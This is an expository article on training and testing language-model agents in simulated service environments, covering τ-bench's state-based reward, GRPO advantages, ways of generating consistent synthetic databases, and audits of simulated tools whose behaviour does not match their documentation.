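# Synthetic databases and state-based rewards in simulated service environments

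## A simulated service, its database and its reward

A simulated service environment is a working imitation of a business's software, such as an online shop's order system or an airline's booking system, filled with invented customers and records. Developers use these environments to train and test language-model agents. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a message or requests an action, a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues. The actions it can request are calls to tools, which are functions with a name and a fixed set of arguments. For example, get_order_details takes an order number and returns the record of that order.

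The tools operate on a database, whose full contents at a given moment are the backend state. A read is a tool call that only returns information, while a write changes the backend state, for example by cancelling an order. Service work usually needs a customer too, and a second language model, called the simulated user, can play that part from a short script. A rollout, often called an "episode", is one complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the final backend state. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

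When a rollout ends, a verifier, which may be a program or another model, turns the evidence into a number called the reward. In a test, the reward is the grade. In reinforcement learning, the trainer also uses it to adjust the model's weights over many rollouts, making the behaviour in high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest and most common arrangement, an agent that reads six records, asks two questions and files a refund gets one score for the whole rollout rather than a score for each step, so if the verifier scores the wrong thing, training will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

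### The τ-bench design

Scoring a service agent by the final state of the database goes back to τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra released in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes two domains, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the team sampled with code that GPT-4 mostly wrote. It also has 115 tasks and seven tools that write to the database.

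Formally, each task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step in a world that the actor sees only in part. The database is the hidden part. The agent can reach it only through tools, and the simulated user knows only its own script and what the agent writes to it. Each tool is an ordinary Python function and follows a fixed rule:

T(state, action) = (new state, result)

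A read leaves the state unchanged, while a write changes it unless the tool rejects the call and returns an error. The same call on the same state always has the same effect, so anyone who knows the starting database and the list of writes can work out the final database exactly.

For example, the shop's exchange tool first checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the items belong to the order, that each replacement is an available variant of the same product, and that the payment method is on the customer's profile. If every check passes, it sets the order's status to "exchange requested" and stores the items, the payment method and the price difference in the order's record.

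Other rules appear only in the domain's written policy, which is included in the agent's prompt, and no code enforces them. For example, the airline's cancellation tool does not check whether a booking meets the policy's conditions for cancellation, so the agent has to check before calling it. In the shop, the agent must list the details of any database write and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it.

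The simulated user introduces randomness. Its script sets out an identity, a request and some preferences, but a language model generates the wording, so the user can be chatty in one rollout and curt in the next. It ends the rollout by sending a stop message when the matter seems settled.

### The Mei Davis task

The running example is a τ-bench task. The customer, Mei Davis, lives in zip code 80217. She is sad and in debt, and she keeps her messages very short. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The simulated user must make both requests together. If only one is possible, she wants the one that saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save.

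She can have a return or an exchange, but not both, because the goods belong to a single delivered order, #W2890441. Under the shop's policy, an agent can return or exchange items only while the order's status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested" and an exchange changes it to "exchange requested", so after doing one, the agent can't do the other.

A good rollout goes roughly like this. The agent finds Mei's account by name and zip code, reads the order, and reads the product records for the pet bed and the chair to find the cheapest available variants. It works out that returning the bottle brings back $54.04 and that the exchange would save $41.64. It tells her both figures and explains that she has to choose. She takes the return. The agent lists the details, gets her "yes", and makes the one write of the whole conversation:

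```
tool:       return_delivered_order_items
order:      #W2890441
item:       2366567022 (the water bottle)
refund to:  credit_card_1061405
```

That call is also the task's answer key. Every τ-bench task carries a list of reference actions, the writes that its author holds to solve it, and optionally a list of strings that the agent must pass on to the user. For Mei Davis the list of actions has this single entry and the strings are "54.04" and "41.64". The agent never sees either list. Running the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database gives the reference end state, and the reward is then

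r = r_action × r_output

Despite its name, r_action is a state check that compares databases rather than the agent's list of calls. It is 1 if the final backend state is identical to the reference end state and 0 otherwise. The other factor, r_output, is a communication check. It is 1 if every required string appears somewhere in the agent's messages to the user and 0 otherwise. The state check relies on each task having exactly one correct outcome, and the annotators at Sierra reworked each script until they believed it did.

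In the good rollout above, the order has the right status, item and card, so r_action = 1. Both amounts are in the messages, so r_output = 1, and r = 1 × 1 = 1. The agent could have read the records in another order, or read twenty more, without changing the reward.

Suppose another rollout files the same return, but the agent tells Mei only that she will get $54.04 back and never mentions the exchange figure. The database is correct, so r_action = 1, but the string "41.64" is missing, so r_output = 0 and r = 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that quoted both amounts and then filed the exchange would also get 0, because r_action would be 0. An agent that did nothing would get 0 too. Multiplying the factors makes the score all-or-nothing, which keeps it easy to interpret but means it doesn't distinguish between failures.

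Yao and colleagues acknowledge the opposite limit, that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a good rollout but not sufficient. An agent that filed Mei's return without waiting for her "yes" would break the policy and still score 1. They accept this because the check runs fast and needs no human judge.

Later versions still score a rollout by what it leaves in the database. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the simulated user its own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, from March 2026, added voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

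### How the score trains the agent

The same agent can get different rewards on different attempts at the same task. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, passed about 61% of single attempts in the shop, but its chance of passing a task all eight times in eight attempts was below 25%. This inconsistency is a problem for a business but useful for training, because the most common training method for these agents compares attempts at the same task.

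The method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The trainer runs a group of rollouts on one task, collects their rewards R, and gives each rollout an advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

A positive advantage makes the agent's actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Because the group's average reward is the baseline, training doesn't need a second model to predict how well the agent should do.

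Say the trainer runs the Mei Davis task eight times, the group size that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, used for their tool-using agents, and two rollouts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The same arithmetic for other results:

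| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on training. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The formula then gives 0/0, so trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the agent's chance of passing and G is the group size. With G = 8, a task that the agent solves a quarter of the time provides no signal in about 10% of groups.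 A task that it solves one time in twenty provides none in about 66% of groups, and the computation used for those groups is wasted.

The trainer then applies the same advantage to every token it optimizes in the rollout, as Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the trainer leaves out those from the tools and the user because the agent did not write them. So in the rollout where the agent forgot to mention $41.64, training penalizes the tokens of the correct refund call as much as those of the incomplete reply. The hope is that this evens out over many groups, because correct refund calls also appear in rollouts that pass.

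The same formula applies when the verifier makes a mistake. Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct but the verifier wrongly fails one of them. With one pass in the group instead of two, the advantage of the wrongly failed rollout drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model learns to avoid something it did right. A verifier that fails all eight rollouts, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, does less harm in training, because every advantage is zero and the group only wastes computing time. In a benchmark, this second error is the more harmful one, because the agent fails every attempt at the task.

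Some trainers skip the division by the standard deviation and use plain R − mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the Mei Davis example. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division biases training by giving questions different weights according to their difficulty. Both methods get their signal from differences in reward within the group, but Bay and Yearick calculate that the size of the update from a task scales with the group's standard deviation when the division is kept and with its square when it is dropped. Dropping it therefore reduces the weight of a task with one pass in eight from 66% to about 44% of the weight of an evenly split one.

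Cheng and colleagues at the bank Capital One applied this recipe to the shop domain of τ²-bench. The average reward on validation tasks rose from about 0.25 early in the run to about 0.44 later. They read these values off dashboard graphs of a single run and had no other training method for comparison, so the result suggests that a model can learn from such a reward, but little more.

### Why a mock service and not a live one

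The formula requires eight attempts at the same task, and this alone nearly rules out using a live shop. The first rollout to return Mei's water bottle would change the status of her order, so the other seven would no longer be attempting the same task. With a mock service, the trainer can restore the database to its starting contents before each attempt.

The copies have to run in parallel to keep training fast. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,024 copies of their database-backed environments in each training step. Each copy has to be separate. Luo and colleagues point out that if two rollouts shared a database, their edits would conflict and the reward would be wrong. In Mei's case, the slower agent would get an error on a correct return, and might still receive a reward for the faster agent's work.

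Training on a live system could also harm customers. An agent in training fails often, and has to, since a group of rollouts without failures yields no signal. Each failure could send a refund to the wrong card or cancel someone's holiday. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, uses simulated tools partly to prevent such unintended effects and partly to keep rollouts reproducible. *ParaAgent* (2026) also cites cost, instability and privacy as reasons to avoid live services. Many businesses also offer no public interface for an agent to call.

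A mock service does not need a database. In *ParaAgent* a language model generates the tools' replies, and the simulator in *PhGPO* can either do the same or replay stored outputs. This is a quick way to cover thousands of tools, but Wang and colleagues object that a model simulating the service can hallucinate, for instance by losing track of a change it has just reported, and that calling a model at every step makes training slow and expensive. Without a database, there is also no table of orders to compare with an answer key. *PhGPO* uses GPT-4o to judge success from the trajectory and the final tool outputs.

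Real tables take more work to set up. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) object that deterministic backends are expensive to build and revise. Even for the small τ-bench shop, people had to design the tables, tools and policy by hand before GPT-4 could help fill in any customer records.

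## Generating a database whose records agree

A short program or a few calls to a language model can fill a mock shop's database with invented customers, but making the records agree with each other is harder. If the records conflict, a competent agent can fail because of the data, and the reward will be wrong.

### Four demands on the records

The following order, slightly abridged, comes from the τ-bench shop:

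```
order "#W2611340"
    user_id:  "james_li_5688"
    items:    Water Bottle 47.84, Office Chair 488.81
    status:   "processed"
    payment:  536.65 from gift_card_1725971
```

James Li's record is consistent because his profile lists both the order and the gift card, and the two prices add up to the payment. Small changes would make it inconsistent.

Every reference has to point to an existing record. Suppose two digits were swapped in the order, giving `user_id: "james_li_5868"`, and no customer had that ID. The shop's exchange tool uses this field to find the customer's payment methods, so the lookup would fail whatever the agent did.

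Values that depend on other values have to match them. If the record had `payment: 563.65` with the same two items, the question "What did I pay?" would have two defensible answers. An agent that added up the prices would fail a communication check based on the recorded payment.

A record's date and status have to be consistent. In τ-bench's airline domain, the current time is 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024, and the policy defines an "available" flight as one that has not taken off. If a flight record had `date: 2024-05-10, status: "available"`, customers could book seats on a flight that should have left five days earlier.

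Finally, every task has to be possible from the initial state. Mei Davis can return her water bottle only because the status of order #W2890441 is "delivered". If the status were "processed", all the order's references, sums and dates could still be correct, but no agent could complete the task.

### What a schema can enforce

A database schema defines the tables, their columns and the rules that the database applies to every write. A schema for the shop's orders could look like this:

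```
CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_id TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
    user_id  TEXT NOT NULL REFERENCES users(user_id),
    status   TEXT CHECK (status IN
             ('pending', 'processed', 'delivered', 'cancelled')),
    total    REAL
);
```

The primary key gives each order a unique number. The word REFERENCES makes user_id a foreign key, a column whose value must match a row in another table. With this rule in force, the database rejects an order for the nonexistent james_li_5868. (SQLite, a common small database engine, ignores foreign keys by default, so the program has to switch the rule on each time it connects.)

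A foreign key only guarantees that some matching record exists. If Mei's order pointed to James Li's gift card, a simple foreign key on the card number would accept it, because the card exists. To prevent this, the designer would need a foreign key that covers both the card number and its owner.

The CHECK rule can compare columns within a row, so it could require an order's delivery date to be no earlier than its purchase date. It can't compare the total with the item prices, which are stored in several rows of another table. To keep the total consistent with the prices, the designer has to either add a trigger, a small piece of code that runs on each write, or compute the total on request instead of storing it. A simple rule also can't catch the out-of-date flight, because the flight's row does not contain the simulated current time.

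No constraint of this kind covers the last requirement, that tasks be possible, because that depends on the tasks as well as the records, and the schema contains no tasks.

Rules can also be too strict. The τ-bench policy lists only the four statuses above, but the return tool writes a fifth, "return requested". This schema would accept every initial record and then block Mei's return.

τ-bench itself stores its data in JSON files, which are structured text with no such rules, so the program that generates the records has to get them right.

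### Starting from the database

Yao and colleagues built each τ-bench domain in three stages. First, they designed the tables, tools and policy by hand, keeping them as simple as possible so that the parts would stay consistent. Next, they wrote one example record and had GPT-4 write a program to sample more like it. They ran the program, had GPT-4 improve it over a few rounds and fixed the remaining details manually.

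The program for the shop's users draws a first name from a list of 30, a last name from another list of 30, and one of 20 cities. It then draws a zip code from that city's range, so a customer in Denver can't have a zip code from Chicago. When it creates a payment method, it compares the new number with all existing ones and draws again if the number is already taken. The records agree because the program derives one value from another. It could produce 10,000 users as easily as 500. For the airline, the team used the same approach to make 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities, and 2,000 reservations.

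The drawback is that a rule missing from the program is missing from all the data. The program gives each gift card a random balance between $0 and $100, regardless of what the card has paid for. James Li's card holds $17, yet it paid for the $536.65 order above. The card could once have held more, so the records don't strictly contradict each other, but the program never puts more than $100 on a card.

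The tasks were written last, around existing records. An annotator drafted an instruction, ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the wording, repeating this until the task seemed unambiguous. The team also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with zero or low success. These checks are a good way to find impossible tasks, but they take a lot of human work, and the process produced only 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

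*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also creates the records before the tasks, but uses models for nearly all the work. A model reads existing collections of tool-use tasks and infers what kind of service each task would need. For each service, it plans the state's contents, the rules and the tools, then writes them as a Python class, which holds both data and the functions that act on it.

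Two further models test the result. One sends 100 tool calls, including deliberately bad ones, such as a call to delete a file that does not exist. The other reads the tool's code, its reply and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85% of these tests. They kept 191 environments, with about 19 tools each.

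A model writes the initial records only after that, and another call then derives a difficult task from them. The records come first because an agent can't cancel an order that isn't in the database. Building an environment cost about $1.02, including $0.77 for the 100 test calls. Each of the roughly 7,000 scenarios (records, a task and its checks) cost about $0.06.

### Starting from the tasks

The opposite order resembles ordinary software development, where a team collects requirements before designing a database. Wang and colleagues follow it in Agent World Model, the pipeline behind the environments that they ran 1,024 at a time. GPT-5 does the writing at each step:

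1. Scenarios. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposes further services and describes them. Filters keep services whose users create and change records, remove near-copies and limit common types such as online shops. News sites drop out, because their value lies in articles that a model can't usefully fake.
2. Tasks. The model writes ten tasks per service, each with the names, numbers or other details needed to carry it out. It assumes that the user has already logged in.
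3. Schema. The model writes a SQLite schema with only the tables that the tasks require. For example, a task to cancel an order implies an orders table with a status column.
4. Records. The model works out what must already be true for each task and writes the statements that insert suitable rows. A task that updates stock needs a product with some stock. A search task needs rows that match and rows that don't, and a deletion task needs a row that can safely disappear.
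5. Tools. The model first specifies each tool's name, arguments and results, and then writes the code. In pilot runs, skipping the specification often led to inconsistent tools in services with more than 30 of them.
6. Verification code. For each task, the model writes a function that compares the database before and after the rollout. GPT-5 also acts as the judge that decides the reward, using the function's output and the trajectory.

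After generating a schema, a set of records or the tools' code, the pipeline runs it. If this causes an error, a separate model call summarizes the error message, and the generating model tries again with the summary in its prompt, up to five times. The pipeline accepts a schema if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and applies the same tolerance to the insert statements. If no attempt is good enough, it continues with the best one. Tolerating some failures saves money, but a task may need a row that failed to load.

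The result was 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records and almost 2,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues also tried the pipeline with two other models on a sample of 100 environments:

| Stage | Success, GPT-5 | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success, Qwen3.5 | Cost per 100 samples, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | – | – | – | $0.43 |
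| Tasks | – | – | – | $0.56 |
| Schema | 88.3% | 100% | 79% | $3.59 |
| Records | 88.2% | 100% | 97% | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | – | – | – | $23.74 |
| Tool code | 86.8% | 99% | 77% | $12.81 |
| Verification code | – | – | – | $2.21 |

The total cost is $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment. Writing the records costs almost four times as much as writing the schema, and specifying the tools costs more than either.

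"Success" here means only that the output ran. An insert statement that gives James Li's order the wrong total of $563.65 causes no error, so it doesn't trigger the repair loop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their loop fixes runtime errors without checking the meaning more deeply. Their prompt for the records requires valid foreign keys and includes instructions to use realistic prices and a variety of dates and statuses, but it has no rule that totals must match items or that dates must fit statuses. Starting from the tasks therefore mainly helps make the tasks possible, and the sums and dates still agree only if the model gets them right.

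### Filling in values later, or borrowing them

One database that serves ten tasks has to meet all their preconditions at once. These can conflict, for example if one task needs an order to be pending and another needs the same order to be delivered. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) avoids this problem by separating field names from their values.

The Alibaba pipeline starts from written descriptions of tools. A model specifies which attributes the state should have, such as "project_id", without giving them values yet. It can already write the tools' code, because code that reads a project's number needs only the field's name. The pipeline then assembles a chain of tools in which each tool's output can serve as the next one's input.

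A model fills in the values only at this point, and another call writes a task that fits both the filled-in state and the chain. The pipeline executes the chain on that state to obtain the reference end state. Cai and colleagues delay filling in the values to keep each task consistent with its environment.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also creates the database contents separately for each scenario, but under stricter rules, since every record must conform to a schema that gives each field a type. This catches a price stored as a word, but not a price that is a valid number and still wrong. A testing agent then checks, among other things, that each tool changes the state as it should, and sends an error report to the agent that writes the code. Xu, Wang and colleagues built 85 environments with 842 tools this way.

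Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, object to inventing the database first at all. If a model designs tools around a made-up database, they argue, the tools' arguments drift away from those of real services, and an agent learns an artificial way of working. They start instead from recorded tool calls, many of them to real services, and group tools that agents use together into 804 environments. What happens next depends on the tools:

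- In 181 environments, at least one tool can change the state. A research agent gathers material from the web and builds a database from it, which then has to pass unit tests and checks on how the state changes.
- Some tools only look things up in a stored state, such as the files in a Google Drive account. Here the recorded outputs become the starting state.
- Tools such as web search need no stored state of their own, so the pipeline replays saved results.

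The recorded outputs have an advantage over invented ones because their values come from a system that actually ran. But they show only part of that system. A recorded list of emails might include a message that nobody opened, and the reference would then point to text that was never recorded. Dong and colleagues guard against such gaps by executing each chain of calls from the starting state and keeping it only if every step works.

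*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest storage of all, replacing the database with a Python dictionary, a plain list of names and values in the program's memory. For each service, a model writes three to five records so that the output of a search tool is a valid input for an update tool. A dictionary doesn't enforce foreign keys, so whether the records agree depends on the model and on the tests that follow.

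Those tests check that each tool accepts valid arguments, returns results in the right form and updates the dictionary correctly. About 20% of the toolsets never passed, mostly because they relied on outside services, complicated real-time data or side effects that a dictionary can't imitate well. Zhou and colleagues ended up with 422 environments and 4,438 tools, which presumably over-represent services that are easy to simulate.

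### How many defects remain

Most generated environments still contain bugs. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 environments and had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the quality of Agent World Model and EnvScaler:

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs, GPT-5.1 as judge | 74% | 88% |
| Environments with bugs, Claude as judge | 83% | 83% |
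| Bugs per environment, GPT-5.1 as judge | 4.13 | 1.82 |
| Bugs per environment, Claude as judge | 2.70 | 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks, GPT-5.1 as judge | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Blocked tasks, Claude as judge | 11.5% | 46.8% |

The share of blocked tasks (tasks that a defect makes impossible to complete) is the most important figure, and it is about four times as high for EnvScaler under both judges. EnvScaler has fewer bugs per environment, but its environments contain only a third as much code. Many bugs affect a single tool or an unusual input, so the bug count is a poor measure of how many tasks an agent can finish.

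The fourfold gap is probably real in direction, since it appeared under two different judges, but its exact size is uncertain. The judges were models, and their bug counts for the same environments differed substantially. The people who ran the comparison also created one of the two systems, and they report manually inspecting only their own environments.

Song and colleagues report much better results for EnvScaler. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and it gave their environments average scores above 8.5 for whether the tools match their descriptions, work correctly and handle bad inputs. The two results are compatible, because none of these scores measures whether a given task is possible with the initial records. For example, a cancellation tool that passes 100 test calls still can't complete a task if the order has already shipped.

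Wang and colleagues attribute 44% of the bugs in their environments to unusual inputs that the code fails to handle, such as a missing value. Another 14% occur when a tool attempts a write that violates a database constraint, either by breaking a foreign key or by duplicating a value that has to be unique. The constraint keeps the bad record out, but the agent's tool call fails. During training, about 4% of rollouts ran into an environment error.

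A better generating model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Claude's schemas, records and code ran in 99% to 100% of cases, compared with 87% to 88% for GPT-5. But 89% of Claude's environments had bugs, compared with 83% of GPT-5's, although Claude's had slightly fewer bugs each.

Blocked tasks are also easy to mistake for difficult ones. Wang and colleagues report that the three models they trained never solved 24% to 28% of their training tasks, and present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. But if 11.5% to 14% of the tasks are blocked, they could account for about half of those never solved. Like a wrong answer key, a blocked task does the most harm in a benchmark, where it makes the test look harder than it is.

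### Realism and near-duplicates

Records can agree with each other and still be unrealistic. In the τ-bench shop, a full-size keyboard with clicky switches costs $231.58 with coloured lighting and $269.16 without lighting. Nothing in the database contradicts these prices, but few real shops would charge $37.58 more for the plainer version. An agent that guessed the cheapest variant by common sense would often be wrong, so it has to read the records.

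Song and colleagues concede that environments written by a model may differ from real systems in their business logic, state and tasks. Their own environments also leave out slow responses, network problems and the typical errors of real software. There is little evidence on how much this affects the records, and most of it comes from reading individual examples.

Real databases also contain many records that are easy to confuse. τ-bench reproduces some of this, partly by accident. Its 30 first names and 30 last names make only 900 combinations, so about 213 of its 500 users should share a full name with another user. The tool that finds a user by name also takes a zip code, and the two together almost always identify one person.

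Products are harder to tell apart. The shop's mechanical keyboard comes in 20 variants that differ in switch type, lighting and size. In one task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange his keyboard for a full-size one with clicky switches and coloured lighting. That variant is out of stock, and in his script he accepts one with no lighting instead. A third full-size variant with clicky switches is also in stock, but it has white lighting and would be the wrong choice.

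Such near-duplicates cause failures. In another task, Mei Kovacs wants to exchange her desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter, then by battery, then by USB. The GPT-4o agent chose the wrong lamp, which Yao and colleagues attribute to its inability to reason over a complex inventory.

Newer pipelines produce far more services but much smaller databases. Agent World Model averages 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven rows per table, and ToolVerse has three to five records for a whole service. Wang and colleagues do ask for rows that fail to match a search, and they found no duplicated functions between their environments, which shows variety across services. But a table with seven products cannot include 20 similar keyboards, so an agent can probably succeed there with a careless search that would fail in a shop with 1,000 orders.

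## Whether a simulated tool does what it reports

Faulty tools can make rewards wrong even when a database's records are consistent and its tasks can be completed. Every state-based reward depends on tools making exactly the change their documentation describes whenever they report success. In the rule T(state, action) = (new state, result), the agent sees only the result and a state check compares only the new state, so the result has to agree with the new state.

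Suppose the shop's return tool confirmed Mei Davis's return but stored nothing. The reference action runs through the same tool, so the reference end state would equal the starting state, and an agent that did nothing would pass the state check. Unlike many bugs in generated environments, this one would produce no error message.

### Testing tools against their documentation

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audits 34 tools that are supposed to write to a simulated service. Nineteen come from τ²-bench, seven from AgentDojo (a security benchmark), five from MM-ToolSandbox (whose tasks involve images), and three from MedAgentBench (clinical tasks on patient records).

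The audit treats a tool's documentation as a contract. A person or a language model reads the text the agent sees, mainly the docstring (the description attached to the tool's code), and turns it into clauses that a program can check. The clauses cover the conditions for a valid call, the changes the call should make, the arguments that should affect the result and the data that should stay the same. Each clause quotes the text that supports it, if any, and a program confirms that the quoted words appear in the documentation.

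In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the refuel_data tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its docstring includes the condition "Line status must be Active" and specifies an error if a check fails. To match its docstring, the tool must return an error and leave the database unchanged when called on an inactive line.

To test this, the checker builds a fresh environment, saves a snapshot of the state, calls the tool and saves a second snapshot. It tries each condition once satisfied and once broken. It also varies each argument that should matter while keeping the others fixed. To break the status condition, it picked a customer with a suspended line:

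```
before:  line L1009, status "Suspended", data_refueling_gb 0.0
call:    refuel_data on L1009 with gb_amount 40.0
result:  "Successfully added 40.0 GB of data for line L1009 for $80.00"
after:   data_refueling_gb 40.0, plus a new draft bill of $80.00
```

The tool should have refused, but the status check appears in its code only as a comment, which Python skips. Barres and colleagues had a language model write the telecom tools and their unit tests, then refined the code by hand until every test passed. A unit test with a suspended line would have exposed the problem.

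The audit defines six classes of defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is missing | MedAgentBench confirms a clinical order that it never stores |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call that its documentation forbids | refuel_data adds data to a suspended line |
| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | AgentDojo's car rental tool leaves the end time out of the booking, but repeats it in the success message |
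| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the advertised changes and omits others | AgentDojo's calendar tool marks an event as cancelled, but the event still appears in the calendar |
| Invariant break | A series of valid calls breaks a rule of the environment | Two valid purchases leave a gift card with a negative balance |
| Reset leak | Resetting the environment doesn't restore the starting state | Mei's order still has the status "return requested" in the next rollout |

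The examples of an invariant break and a reset leak are hypothetical, because the audit found neither in a published benchmark.

Among the 34 tools, the team confirmed seven tool defects and one flaw in a grader. These counts can't be used to estimate how common such defects are, because the team included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench for defects it already knew about. For AgentDojo, the team also tested all 25 tools that write data and found at least five that don't match their documentation. The calendar tool was the only one of these where the checker's test calls found a defect in code that nobody had suspected.

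The true number could well be higher. When the team planted faults in real tools, the checker caught 11 and missed 33, mostly because no test call revealed them, though some may have had no effect. It also raised false alarms on two of five harmless cases that resembled defects, such as setting a booking's baggage count to the number it already had. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore confirmed every reported defect by reading the source code.

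### Clinical orders that never reach the record

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks on a server that holds the records of about 100 patients. The agent reads records with GET requests and orders tests or medication with POST requests. The benchmark program forwards GET requests to the server but not POST requests. It only checks that a POST request contains valid JSON, then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully".

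The benchmark's developers made this choice because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and without writes there is nothing to restore between tasks. They explain this in their paper, but the agent never receives the explanation.

The grader also relies on the success message. It finds the requests in the transcript that received this message and checks their contents. Half of the 300 tasks belong to categories that can require a write. For 60 of these, the grader uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads stored records but doesn't check them for the new order. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent a suitable request. That is useful evidence about its clinical decisions, but it doesn't show that the agent can get an order into a patient's record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe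 Clinical Actions?* (2026), a later study on the same benchmark, describes its judges as evaluating proposed orders rather than completed actions.

The false message can also mislead a careful agent. If the agent looks up the order to check its work, the request goes to the real server, which has no record of it. The agent might then send the order again.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that their agents sent 189 service requests, such as referrals, over 1,000 rollouts, and that the server contained none of them afterwards. The team then sent the same order to two addresses on the server. One address created the order and the other rejected it with an error, but the benchmark reports success for both. An agent that uses the wrong address therefore never sees the error that would help it correct the mistake.

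This didn't inflate the scores in their experiment, since none of the 251 passing rollouts used an address that the server would have rejected. But the agents ran on only two small models, so the result may not hold for others. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues suggest that the benchmark at least return the server's real errors, because a rejected request changes nothing that would need to be reset.

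Simulated tools can also perform real writes. *PhysicianBench* (2026) runs each task in a separate container with its own patient-record server, and POST requests to that server create actual orders.

### From a defect to a changed score

The third case is cancel_reservation in τ²-bench's airline domain. The tool refunds the customer and sets the booking's status to "cancelled", but it doesn't make the seats available again. If a family cancels three seats on a full flight, the flight stays full and the next customer can't book. The developers knew about this, because the code writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that the agent can't see. *GRADUS* (2026) formally specifies the same tool and also lists unchanged seat availability among the tool's effects.

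A defect like this doesn't necessarily make any score wrong. The audit distinguishes three levels:

- A task is exposed if its score depends on a field that the defect affects.
- A trajectory reaches the defect if it calls the tool in the situation that triggers it.
- A verdict changes if the evaluator would give a different score with a correct tool.

The results for the two τ²-bench defects differ greatly between levels:

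| | refuel_data | cancel_reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 1,135 of 2,285 | 50 of 50 |
| Replayed reference paths that reach the defect | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Constructed paths with a changed verdict | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 of 6 |

All 50 airline tasks are exposed to defects because the evaluator compares a hash of the whole database, so a defect in any field could in principle change a task's result. The telecom evaluator uses state assertions instead, which allows a more precise count of exposed tasks. The full generated telecom set has 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark normally uses 114.

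To see whether a score would change, the team repaired both tools and replayed reference actions with the original and repaired versions. Nothing changed for refuel_data because the reference actions refuel only active lines, where both versions do the same thing. The refuel call is identical in all 1,120 tasks whose reference actions include one.

To trigger the defect, the team then took the reference actions for each of the 1,120 tasks and added a call to suspend the line just before the refuel and another to resume it just after. All 1,120 modified paths earned the full reward with the original tool and failed with the repaired one, which refuses to refuel a suspended line. When the team left out the call to resume the line, switching tools changed the verdict for only 312 tasks. The other 808 failed with either tool because the suspended line broke assertions unrelated to the refuel.

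The count is 1,120 because the audit constructed one path for each task that includes a refuel. It is one finding repeated 1,120 times and doesn't measure how many agents received a wrong score. An agent has little reason to suspend a line that it is about to refuel. A real agent could also respond to the repaired tool's error by resuming the line and trying again, which a fixed list of calls can't do. The team had no recorded agent rollouts to search for such paths, so the audit gives no grounds for correcting any published τ²-bench score.

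Replaying the reference actions is a weak test of the tools. Barres and colleagues use such a replay to verify their generated tasks, and it works well for confirming that a task has a solution. But the reference actions only reach states that the task's author planned for, whereas an agent in training may reach many others. Finding defects in those states requires testing calls that the tool should reject.

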